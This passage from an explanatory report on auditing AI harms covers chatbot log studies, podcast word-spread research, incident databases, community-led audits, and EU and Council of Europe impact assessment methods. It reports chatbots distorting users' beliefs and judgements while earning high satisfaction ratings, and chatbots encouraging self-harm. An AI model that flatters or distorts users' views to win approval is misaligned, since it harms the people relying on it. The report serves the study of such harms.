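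A change in who leaves ratings could explain the rising share of worrying conversations. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, of which 300 are worrying and 5,000 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 7,500, and the share of worrying conversations rises from 3% to 4% even though there are still only 300. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. The researchers don't attribute the trend to any single cause, which seems right.

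Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three distortions, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs of an actual distorted value judgement or action, often because the user expressed regret. Some users who had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives later wrote things like "it wasn't me". (The classifier did flag some distorted value judgements in this set, unlike in the December sample.)

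User satisfaction is therefore a poor proxy for this harm, and a company that trains its model to raise satisfaction could make the harm worse. Still, some people want a firm opinion and remain glad they got one. Regret is also a poor proxy, since people regret break-up messages they wrote by themselves, and a friend who is asked "am I wrong?" may give an equally confident verdict. To find out what effect the chatbot had, an auditor would have to contact users weeks later, ask whether they still stood by their decisions, and compare them with people who had faced similar dilemmas without it.

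An outside auditor couldn't have carried out the study without Anthropic's cooperation. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions so that others could use them on different chatbots, but anyone who does so still needs those chatbots' logs. A company could let an auditor choose the dates, run a classifier inside the company's systems and take away only the totals. That would protect users' privacy and prevent the company from choosing a flattering week, though the auditor would still have to trust that the logs were complete.

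### Words that spread from chatbots to people

Researchers who study public speech and writing don't need a company's permission, and they can compare today's language with language from before ChatGPT. The most thorough attempt so far is by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, revised 2026). They had GPT models edit human-written texts and identified the words the models favoured most, such as "delve". Then they tracked those words in 824,634 podcast episodes, using a filter to keep only conversations that sounded unscripted.

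For each word, the researchers built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mix estimates how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. In sports podcasts, the share was slightly below the estimate. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

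Use of "delve" later fell below its expected level, after people began to associate it with AI and newer models stopped using it so often. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. A company that tested only for "delve" in 2026 might wrongly conclude that the influence had ended.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise of AI-favoured words in unscripted speech, weaker than the rise in writing. Many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, so AI may have amplified an existing trend. The synthetic control accounts for some of this by matching earlier trends. Yakura and colleagues also tested various earlier dates as if ChatGPT had been released then, and found no comparable jump.

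They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words without realising it, but not that the effect lasts beyond the session.

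None of this amounts to a harm to culture yet, because more people can say "meticulous" without anyone losing anything. The words that ChatGPT underuses didn't become rarer in the podcasts, which is some evidence that the words it overuses aren't driving out others. But the podcasts were all in English, and their hosts and guests aren't typical speakers. An auditor worried about erasure could apply the same method to a dialect's forms of address, using old and new recordings of local radio, and ask speakers what any disappearing forms had meant to them.

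### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects news reports and public submissions about failures of AI systems. The definition of AI harm in its *CSETv1 Charts* requires that someone or something has experienced a harm that can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The gradual loss of a dialect is unlikely to qualify because it has many possible causes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that incident databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that accumulate over time are unlikely to appear in them.

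The databases contain many intangible harms. In the 1,331 child-related incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected, harm was concentrated in categories such as dignity, representation and psychological well-being. In one case, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to create fake nude images of their classmates. The harm was mostly intangible, but the incident was a clear event with identifiable victims and press coverage. Gradual harms are harder to record than intangible ones. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has added a category for "Epistemic Harm", but it rates incidents one at a time and so, by its own account, doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events.

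Rising counts are also difficult to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the system, and how often its use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries combined many cases, and three others described safety tests.

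Their framework lets analysts decline to give an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Most harms to values and culture would probably have ranges that wide, but it is still useful for an auditor to report that a harm is too uncertain to estimate.

The data are also uneven. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, databases that rely on the media over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Companies have better records of their own failures, but documenting harm can expose them to lawsuits, according to the AI Incident Database. Reporting laws don't fill the gap. California's, for example, covers only a few developers and events such as catastrophic harm and security breaches, as Mengesha and colleagues explain. A gradual change in how people judge one another wouldn't trigger a report.

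### Should auditors examine individual interactions?

In August 2026 Hannah Cha argued in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that auditors of personalised chatbots have to look for harm within users' own interactions. These chatbots adapt to each user, so a test without any conversation history may examine behaviour that no regular user sees. People from the same group can interpret the same answer differently, and one person's interpretation can change. For example, someone may at first enjoy suggestions of dishes from their own culture and later find them stereotyped.

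Cha proposes that users should be able to mark a harmful moment during the conversation, explain it if they wish, and adopt or reject descriptions of harm that other people have written. Cha prefers this to having the chatbot learn what each user finds harmful, because the people who least fit its default assumptions would have to correct it most often and reveal the most about themselves.

Good evidence shows that tests of single answers miss some harms. Jiao and colleagues discuss a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, and they note that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. In the Claude study, the potential for reality distortion escalated during most flagged conversations. But auditors don't always need real users to study this. They could invent several months of history, load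 it into the chatbot's memory and see how its answers change. They need live interactions when the harm depends on how a particular person takes an answer.

A more serious limitation is that Cha's argument covers only *experiential harms*, which users can recognise and report feeling bad about. Users fail to notice many harms to values. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, and 97% of the players in the picture game didn't notice the chatbot's choice of words. A button for reporting harm would have been little use to either group. One interaction is also too small a unit for detecting harms to culture, since nobody could detect the spread of "delve" from a single conversation.

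To look for harms that users don't feel, an auditor could recruit people who agree to share several months of conversations. Half of them, chosen at random, would use the chatbot with its memory switched off. The auditor would regularly ask both groups about moral questions without mentioning the chatbot. At the end, the auditor would show each person the passages that came before a change in their answers and ask whether they accepted how their view had changed. The logs would also contain intimate details about partners, relatives and colleagues who had never agreed to take part, and the auditor would have to remove those details before anyone read the logs.

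## Interpretive studies and audits by affected communities

The main evidence in interpretive studies is a community's own accounts of where an AI system succeeded or failed. A chatbot's log may show that someone asked for a picture of a wedding, rejected the result and tried again four times, but it rarely shows what was wrong with the pictures. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that adds a community's accounts to its conversation logs.

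### Thin and thick descriptions

In 1968 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle considered how to describe a boy who quickly closes one eye. The boy may have a twitch, or he may be signalling to a friend, making fun of someone else's clumsy wink, or practising that joke in front of a mirror. A camera would record much the same movement each time. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a thin description, and a report of what the boy meant by it a thick one. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz built on this idea in 1973, arguing that ethnographers' main job is to work out what actions mean to the people involved.

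Qadri and colleagues applied the distinction between thin and thick evaluation to AI-generated pictures of South Asia. Counting the saris in a set of pictures is a thin evaluation. In a thick evaluation, people from the region explain what the pictures convey to them and discuss it with one another.

Local research partners recruited 37 participants: 11 in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Each participant first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local place or event, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the pictures, and each participant commented alone on whether the pictures from their own prompts were good representations of their experience. Having participants comment alone was a sensible precaution, because the first confident speaker in a group can influence everyone else. The researchers deliberately didn't define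 "good" or "representation".

Participants then joined four-hour workshops, where they compared their judgements, tried to improve the pictures with new prompts, and discussed what they wanted from the pictures. The researchers transcribed the recordings and translated them where necessary. They labelled passages with short codes and grouped the codes into themes over several meetings, a method called thematic analysis. They identified five dimensions of representation.

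| Dimension | Example from the workshops | What an auditor could score |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness: a real object looks wrong | Participants couldn't get a correct picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower | The share of pictures that match photographs of the tower |
| Missingness: expected things are absent | A participant saw no beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka, an island | How often certain items appear, once local people have listed them |
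| Specificity: details belong to another group or region | A Pakistani participant thought the women's long dresses looked Arab | Labels by people who know the regional differences |
| Coherence: elements don't belong together | People were boating at a Sikh temple, which a participant said never happens | Known mistakes, though new ones need a local viewer |
| Connotation: the picture implies something unwelcome | Every Pakistani man had a beard, which participants linked to Western stereotypes | The share of men with beards, but not what the beards imply |

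Only incorrectness can be judged by comparing the picture with a fixed object. Qadri and colleagues expect ordinary scoring to work best for incorrectness, though they say this still needs testing. For the other four, an auditor can't start counting until someone local has said what to count, and the count may still fail to capture the problem. For example, the pictures could show exactly the right share of bearded men and still look to a Pakistani viewer like a foreigner's idea of Pakistan.

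The participants also disagreed about what the pictures should achieve, a dispute that more accurate measurement can't settle. In one workshop, some wanted modern, attractive scenes to counter stereotypes. Others wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in, and one said that only officials and ambassadors would want them removed.

### Turning local judgement into a score

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to derive a repeatable score from such discussions. They ran workshops with 27 people, some of them blind or partially sighted people in the UK and the others residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed pictures of objects they knew well, such as guide canes, braille notetakers and Kerala's racing boats. The researchers turned the points of agreement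 into five to ten core criteria for each object, and a picture had to meet all of them to pass.

Workshop participants contributed knowledge that a model lacked. When the researchers had GPT-4o write criteria for a braille notetaker, the criteria required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also expressed preferences that factual knowledge alone could not supply. Notetakers come with either ordinary or braille keyboards, and participants consistently wanted pictures to show the braille kind because it emphasises reading and writing by touch.

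Applying the criteria automatically worked less well. On 50 new pictures of notetakers, a human annotator passed 8% and GPT-4o passed about 20%. GPT-4o agreed with the annotator on 65% of the pictures the annotator had passed and 83% of those the annotator had failed. The share of its passes that were wrong is therefore about

$$\frac{0.92\times0.17}{0.08\times0.65+0.92\times0.17}\approx 75\%.$$

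The model reached 98% agreement when judging whether a cane was white, but only 39% when judging whether braille dots formed a valid character. Many of the criteria it got wrong were highly important to participants. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would have to check this for each criterion.

### What teachers in Hawai'i noticed

Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and some of their teachers use chatbots to prepare the lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators from two elementary schools. Participants described their worries, reacted to examples of AI output and sketched tools for checking it. This was a design study rather than an audit, because nobody compared a system with set criteria, but it gives a good idea of what local criteria might include.

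One example was a maths puzzle for children in Honolulu, in which Malia picks four more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picks twice as many as Kai, and together they pick 28. Most participants found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i. Participants suggested using taro instead, which is more familiar to the children. The puzzle also has no whole-number answer. If Kai picks $k$ pineapples, then $5k+4=28$, so Kai picks 4.8. An ordinary output test would catch that mistake, but if the total were changed to 29, the puzzle would pass the test and still contain the reference that most participants found offensive.

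Some of the other complaints were about simple errors, as when ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about Māui. A test could catch these if its writer knew the stories. Others were about emphasis, as when ChatGPT's account of Captain Cook left out the diseases his crew brought and his attempt to kidnap a chief, although what it included may have been accurate. Pictures of a "modern" Hawaiian classroom looked to participants like one from the 1980s and showed only Polynesian children.

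The most distinctive request was for a way to trace a source's lineage. A Hawaiian proverb can have several legitimate interpretations, so participants in one workshop wanted to know who had written an interpretation and who had taught that person. An automatic citation check could confirm that a source exists, but wouldn't provide this information.

Each workshop began with a presentation that covered AI's biases, and the examples the researchers chose for it may have prompted some of the concerns. Those examples are less likely to have prompted the request for lineages, since they were about content and not sources.

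### Four audits by queer participants

In *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) describe a 90-minute workshop at an AI conference in which 16 queer participants examined four kinds of system. The participants sorted possible harms under headings from research on children's online safety: content (what the system produces), conduct (what behaviour it enables), contact (whom it connects or separates) and contract (the terms on which people deal with it). They used a worksheet that covered each stage of development, from defining the problem to evaluating the result.

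Many of the harms they identified would leave no trace in a system's outputs:

- A therapy chatbot for queer teenagers might give warm answers that users rate highly and still keep them from seeking professional help. Participants added that for someone with no safe access to a therapist, the chatbot could be worth the risk.
- A free chatbot might use what people say about coming out to target advertising. The answers alone wouldn't reveal this.
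- A system that removes sexually explicit images might apply its definition perfectly. The participants questioned who had written the definition, and whether it treated queer bodies as more obscene than others.
- People who label hateful posts to train such systems may do distressing work for very low pay. A model could produce the same outputs if its labellers were well paid and looked after.

These harms are plausible, but the workshop didn't establish that any particular product causes them. Participants examined types of system and had 30 minutes for the main analysis, so the exercise was closer to an impact assessment than an audit, as defined earlier. All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected data, but the worksheet had asked them about both. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge running no technical audit for comparison,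 so they can't show that technical auditors would have missed the harms. The participants had technical backgrounds in AI, and other queer people might raise different concerns.

### The steps of a community-led audit

Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, set out a procedure that the Eticas Foundation has used on real systems. Suppose a tenants' association suspects that the housing office's model ranks Somali families too low. The association and an auditor would work through nine steps:

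1. Choose the system by listening to applicants, and check that some way of examining it exists.
2. Study how the office uses it and what applicants have experienced.
3. Map everyone who builds it, runs it or lives with its decisions.
4. Find out what data they can lawfully obtain.
5. Bring in allies, such as a legal advice charity.
6. Agree on the questions, methods and timetable.
7. Collect the data, with written consent.
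8. Analyse it together, with the applicants interpreting the experiences and the auditor explaining the technical parts.
9. Write recommendations that the association can use.

Applicants can supply data that the auditor couldn't get alone. Under European data protection law, people may request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them. If enough applicants did this, they could pool their copies.

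Eticas worked with the prisoners' rights group Iridia to audit RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. They combined interviews and observation with a statistical analysis of proxy data. The people most affected by the system knew the least about it, and prison workers said they didn't understand how it worked and didn't feel able to contradict its risk levels. A test of predictive accuracy would have missed both findings. They matter for legitimacy, because human oversight does little good if the people overseeing a system don't feel free to disagree with it.

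Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise planning an audit around what the community may do afterwards, such as go to court. This makes the audit more useful, but critics can then say that the auditor chose the questions to win a case. Publishing the code and anonymised data, which they also encourage, lets opponents repeat the analysis, though the choice of questions may still be one-sided. Commercial auditors have biases too, and *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) points out that the market may give them reasons not to challenge the status quo.

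### Checking a qualitative finding

An auditor who relies on interviews has to show that the conclusions aren't just personal opinions. Qualitative researchers have developed checks for this, and Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba set out many of them in 1985.

The first is purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they are likely to know. For the housing letters, an auditor might choose recently refused applicants, someone who won an appeal, fluent Somali speakers and the staff who sign the letters. If the auditor records the reason for each choice, readers can see who is missing.

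Triangulation means comparing different kinds of evidence. If applicants call the letters humiliating, the auditor reads the letters, goes through the complaints and interviews staff. The auditor also looks for contrary cases, such as applicants who found the letters respectful, and revises the conclusion to account for them. In Hawai'i, for instance, some participants saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle. A careful auditor would conclude that recognising the problem depends partly on local knowledge.

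The auditor can then show participants a draft and ask whether it reflects what they meant. Their agreement is helpful but not conclusive, since people may be polite or may not want to see an unflattering remark in print. The auditor also keeps a trail from the recording to the transcript, codes, themes and conclusions, an idea Lincoln and Guba borrowed from financial auditing. A second auditor can trace any conclusion back to what people said, which fits ISO's requirement that someone else could verify the evidence.

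Statistical reliability is the extent to which different people who apply the same codes to the same passages get the same result. Zhao and colleagues report no figure for it because they wanted to identify themes, not count them. Three researchers coded each workshop's material independently and discussed their differences, which is reasonable for that purpose. Although readers can check whether the quoted passages support a theme, they can't tell whether another team would have found the same themes.

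These studies are small, but a few dozen people can discover most harms that one person in ten would notice and mention. If participants are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ mentions such a harm is $1-0.9^n$, which is 69% for 11 people, 90% for 22 and 98% for 37. The studies are too small to show how common a view is. If 4 of 22 people mention a harm, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%, even if the sample is random. These samples weren't random either. The teachers in Hawai'i volunteered to stay after school, so colleagues who refuse to use AI may never have come.

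### Disagreement within a group

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, planned a benchmark of cultural sensitivity, but participants in their early workshops warned them against a universal test. They developed a procedure in which people from the same country write down what they expect, generate pictures, score them and discuss the scores. In a trial with small groups from eight countries and 312 pictures from Google's Gemini, average agreement within groups ranged from −0.06 in the Nigerian group to 0.53 in the Pakistani one, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

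Such low agreement would normally count against a measure, but the discussions often explained it. The only German speaker in the Swiss group gave low marks to pictures that showed "Swiss" people in Bavarian lederhosen, a mistake the French speakers hadn't noticed. A majority vote would have overruled that person. High agreement, in turn, may reflect how similar the participants are. The Pakistani and Irish groups agreed most, and each consisted of women in the same age range. An auditor could therefore raise the agreement score just by inviting similar people.

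Scores are also hard to interpret without context. The Swiss group found stereotypes in every picture but called none of them demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to tourists. The Ugandan group found 60% of its pictures demeaning, partly because they showed rural poverty even when the prompt named the capital. Irish participants gave fairly positive emotional ratings to family pictures and laughed at all the alcohol in them, but in discussion they also identified small insults that added up.

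Johnson and colleagues' participants disagreed on 33% of the workshop pictures. The researchers left the most disputed criteria out of their rubrics, and acknowledge that this risks reproducing the dominant view within a group. It would be better for an audit report to include the disagreements and people's reasons. Some disagreements, like the one about lederhosen, are factual and can be settled by looking up the answer. Others require a decision about what a picture should achieve, as with the electricity poles.

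It is often unclear who has the right to make that choice. A city can draw a citizen panel from its list of residents, but few cultures have such a list. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people with more cultural expertise should make the harder judgements and that newcomers should learn from them, but someone would have to decide who counts as an expert. Participants in their workshops disagreed about who should run an auditing tool. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. An auditor can't remove this problem but can state whose judgement the report relies on.

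### The burden, and comparing systems

Community audits require work from people who may already be worse off because of the system. The pay can be very unequal. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, about £5, in India. Participants may also lose control of what they contribute. Some of the teachers in Hawai'i were afraid to put their own teaching materials online in case someone misused them.

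*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a ledger that links each contribution to any change it leads to in the system. Before-and-after tests would confirm the change, and developers could run them again on later versions to see whether the improvement lasted. This would make it harder for a company to hold a workshop and ignore the results. However, the ledger depends on the developer's cooperation, and it would have no improvement to trace for a community that does not want the system at all.

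Comparing systems is also difficult when each community has its own criteria. Qadri and colleagues aim for *transferability*, which means describing the setting in enough detail for readers to judge whether a finding applies to their own. They don't claim that their findings generalise. Transferability suits a housing office that wants to learn from another city, but is less helpful to a buyer choosing between two models. The buyer could show the same people unlabelled outputs from both models and have them discuss which are better and why. That gives a fair comparison for those people and prompts. Repeating it for thousands of communities isn't feasible, as Johnson and colleagues say of their own method, and the results go out of date. Participants in Pakistan complained that the pictures showed the country as it was in the 1970s, and a fixed list of local criteria would eventually become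 outdated too.

### Why numbers get more attention

Widder (2024) interviewed 75 people who work in or around technology and argued in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* that AI ethics favours quantified knowledge. Ethics work gains authority when it looks like engineering, as with model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's tests and intended uses. Colleagues take complaints based on personal experience less seriously. Widder argues that each success for quantified ethics therefore risks making these complaints even easier to dismiss.

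Widder recruited partly through participants' recommendations, so the interviews show that this happens but not how often. Rismani and colleagues' review found few measures of cultural harm, which is consistent with the argument, because researchers who trust mainly numbers may neglect whatever is hard to count. But numbers have also helped people whose complaints companies might have ignored. Widder gives the example of Gender Shades, a study that measured differences in face recognition by gender and skin type and was later cited in testimony to the US Congress.

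Widder would have researchers keep counting, but with "humble technical practices" that make the limits of their numbers clear. In Johnson and colleagues' test, 40% of the guide cane pictures met every criterion. An auditor following Widder's advice would report alongside that figure that ten blind or partially sighted people helped write the criteria, and that the criteria leave out red tape on the cane because those people disagreed about it. Some readers will want to know about this omission because in Britain, red bands on a white cane usually mean that the user is deafblind.

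## Rights and impact assessments that grade severity

Auditors can use logs, experiments and workshops to show that a harm exists, but an organisation that finds many harms also has to decide which to deal with first. Human rights assessors have long had to prioritise harms that have no common unit, such as intimidation and loss of privacy. They usually grade each harm on an ordinal scale and give reasons for the grade.

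### Scale, scope and remedy

The usual tests of severity come from the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. An assessor asks how grave the harm is for those it affects (its scale), how many people it affects (its scope), and whether a remedy could leave them at least as well off as before. A harm can be severe on one of these tests alone.

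Suppose the housing office finds three problems. The model wrongly dropped 12 families from the queue, and some of them spent the winter in cars. A slightly insulting phrase went out in 30,000 letters. A clerk has been using the model to rewrite an archive of old tenants' letters in standard English, then deleting the originals. The harm to the families is the greatest in scale and the insult is the widest in scope, but an apology and a new template would largely remedy the insult. Nobody can recover the deleted letters. The Guiding Principles tell companies to start with the most severe harms and with those that would become impossible to remedy if the response were delayed, so the office should stop the deletions today, even though the families have suffered more.

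Scope, the number of people affected, matters most for diffuse harms, which look trivial to an assessor who considers only a typical user. But the decline of a language or of a court's authority is more than the sum of individual losses, so counting the people affected doesn't fully measure it. The Guiding Principles also treat severity as relative to the other harms the same company has found. One company may therefore rate a harm "high" that another rates "medium", and an auditor can't compare the ratings without reading the reasons for them.

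### What Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk AI system. These rights are mainly those in the EU Charter, which include non-discrimination, good administration and an effective remedy. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It covers the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure.

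The housing office would probably have to comply, because the list includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public assistance. It would have to:

1. describe the process in which it will use the model, from application to refusal letter
2. state for how long and how often it will use the model
3. identify the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
4. identify the specific risks of harm to them, using information from the model's provider
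5. describe how staff will oversee the model
6. plan what to do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how applicants can complain.

The office then sends the results to a national market surveillance authority. Under the paragraphs reproduced in *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, the office may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, but must update its assessment when any of these elements changes.

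The list in Article 27 doesn't require the office to grade anything or consult anyone. Some academic summaries still mention a six-week consultation period, which was in the European Parliament's 2023 draft but not in the final article. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to consumers usually has no duty under Article 27, so the article largely misses harms to values. It works better for harms to legitimacy, because an auditor can check a refusal letter against the rights to good administration and an effective remedy.

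These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The housing office could therefore have until 2030, and a bank with an old, unchanged credit model may never have to assess it. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a critique by a European civil-society group, warns that providers of non-compliant systems are likely to rush them to market before the rules start, and the exemption does give them a reason to do so.

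The amendments changed Article 27 itself very little. The original text said the rights assessment should "complement" any data protection impact assessment that already met one of the obligations. An organisation may now refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in, and the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office has to develop must allow for this. The six elements and the duty to notify remain. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's list of eight changes to prioritise, doesn't mention Article 27.

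Many organisations will be able to reuse their data protection assessments when they assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights. In *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, Pandit and Rintamäki (2024) counted 25 high-risk conditions in Annex III of the AI Act and found that 22 of them already required a data protection assessment. Such an assessment covers people's rights in general, but it starts from what an organisation does with personal data. A demeaning letter template contains no personal data until someone fills it in, so an office that reuses too much of its data protection assessment could miss it.

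### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a more detailed method called HUDERIA. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 for voluntary use. HUDERIA covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights, so it is better suited to harms to legitimacy.

Assessors first look for risk factors in the system's purpose, how its developers built it and where people will use it, and then decide whether it needs a fuller assessment. They identify who could be affected and involve those people in proportion to the risk. They then grade each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Finally, they plan how to avoid or reduce the harms, or to compensate people for any that remain. They repeat this process as the system or its setting changes.

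For the housing office, the main advantage over Article 27 is the consultation. Refused applicants could explain that a reassuring letter had stopped them from appealing, which staff wouldn't learn by filling in a form. But the early screening could rule out a diffuse harm before anyone consults the people affected, because a system that does very little to each person looks safe at first.

### Why severity has no unit

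The AI Act also defines risk by probability and severity, but gives no method for combining them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines what each part of that definition could mean.

Probability turns out to be ambiguous, because it depends on the event. Suppose each refusal letter has a 1 in 2,000 chance of misleading someone into missing the deadline for an appeal. If the office sends 10,000 letters a year, and the cases are independent, the chance that at least one person misses the deadline is

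$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 99\%.$$

The office could truthfully report either figure. It could also read 30 letters, find nothing wrong and report a probability of zero, although the true rate could easily be nearly 10%. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". Organisations that assess their own systems choose the interpretation that suits them, and have a reason not to collect much data. Gasiola and colleagues propose requiring estimates under several interpretations, which takes little work and would expose the misleading zero from the 30 letters.

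Severity is harder to grade because loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, people value the same thing differently, and a system's effects may spread too far for anyone to follow. There is also no common unit. Money can measure harm to property, but not to freedom of expression or the rule of law, and the Commission said in 2021 that it couldn't quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on these effects. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. But the award settles one person's claim, and an assessor can't use it to work out how many such transfers would be as bad as one unfair trial.

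Gasiola and colleagues propose grading severity on an ordinal scale. They argue that the Act implies a *severity-first* approach, in which the regulator assesses severity and considers probability only for systems above a threshold. Some of the Act's bans support this reading because they apply however unlikely the harm is. Gasiola and colleagues combine severity grading with a balancing analysis, which weighs the risk against the system's purpose and then the benefit of regulating against its cost. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but makes an exception for medical and safety purposes.

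Grading severity first protects people from rare disasters better than an average would, but it works for diffuse harms only if the severity grade includes scope. Gasiola and colleagues point out that small harms from single social media posts can add up to a serious one. If an assessor grades each post separately, the platform never reaches the severity threshold and nobody estimates the total harm.

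Another problem is that Gasiola and colleagues base their balancing analysis on expected risk, which is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its severity. Ordinal grades can't support that calculation, and neither can the court rulings they would use to find out how judges rank competing interests.

### Why multiplying grades goes wrong

Many risk registers multiply a severity grade from 1 to 5 by a likelihood grade from 1 to 5. Say the housing office gives the loss of a family's home severity 5 and likelihood 2, and gives insulting letters severity 3 and likelihood 4. The scores are

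$$5\times2=10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\times4=12,$$

so the letters come first. But the numbers 1 to 5 only put the severity grades in order. The labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 do that equally well, and some of the scales that Gasiola and colleagues cite do space their grades geometrically. With those labels, the scores are

$$16\times2=32 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 4\times4=16,$$

and the lost home comes first. Nothing about the families or the letters has changed. Adding the grades doesn't help either, since a tie at 7 becomes 18 against 8.

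If one harm is at least as high as another on both scales and higher on one, it ranks above the other under any labels that keep the levels in order. But in 100 of the 300 pairs of different cells on a five-by-five grid, one harm is more severe and the other more likely, and whoever chooses the labels can make either come first. A third of the possible comparisons therefore depend on a choice that the assessor may not have noticed making.

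An assessor can handle those cases without arithmetic by ranking harms by severity and using likelihood only to break ties, which would put the lost home first. Another option is to decide in advance what should happen in each cell of the grid, for instance that a harm with severity 5 always goes to the head of the office unless its likelihood is 1. People can then read and dispute the judgement behind the decision. Assessors can also count how many harms received each grade. If several people grade the same harm, they can report the median, though it's better to show all the grades, because 1, 3 and 5 have the same median as 3, 3 and 3.

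Multiplying likelihood by severity can be legitimate if both are measurable quantities, such as the probability of eviction and the number of families evicted. If severity is a grade such as "serious damage to dignity", the product has no meaning, however carefully the assessor chose the grade.

### Estimating the risk, then balancing it

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating the size of the risk and then applying a legal balancing test. The first step adapts a model from climate science. Likelihood depends on the sources of harm and the measures against them, while severity also depends on what is exposed and how vulnerable it is. The second step is *proportionality*, which courts use when rights conflict. The assessor asks whether the aim is legitimate, whether the system helps to achieve it,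 whether a less harmful method would achieve it too, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the right.

These questions can settle a case without a precise severity grade. If a simple points system would allocate flats as well as the model does, and applicants could understand it, the model fails on necessity. *Impact Matters!* has a similar criterion, which requires a project to explain publicly why its AI outperforms the alternatives.

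Ferrigno and colleagues also want the assessor to state a general rule as well as a verdict on the case. The housing office might conclude that it may use the model as long as an officer can reverse any refusal. New facts can overturn that conclusion. If the logs show that no officer has reversed a refusal in two years, the office has to reconsider. Stating the rule would help auditors check whether its conditions still hold.

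The proposal is weaker where it turns the balance back into a number. The assessor ranks the rights at stake in each use of the system, and a right in position $x$ on a list of $y$ rights gets the weight $y/x$. The score is the total weight of the protected rights minus that of the harmed ones. Suppose a university's scholarship system harms privacy, the first of four rights, and leaves the other three intact. If those three don't conflict with one another, its score is

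$$\left(\frac{4}{2}+\frac{4}{3}+\frac{4}{4}\right)-\frac{4}{1}\approx 0.33.$$

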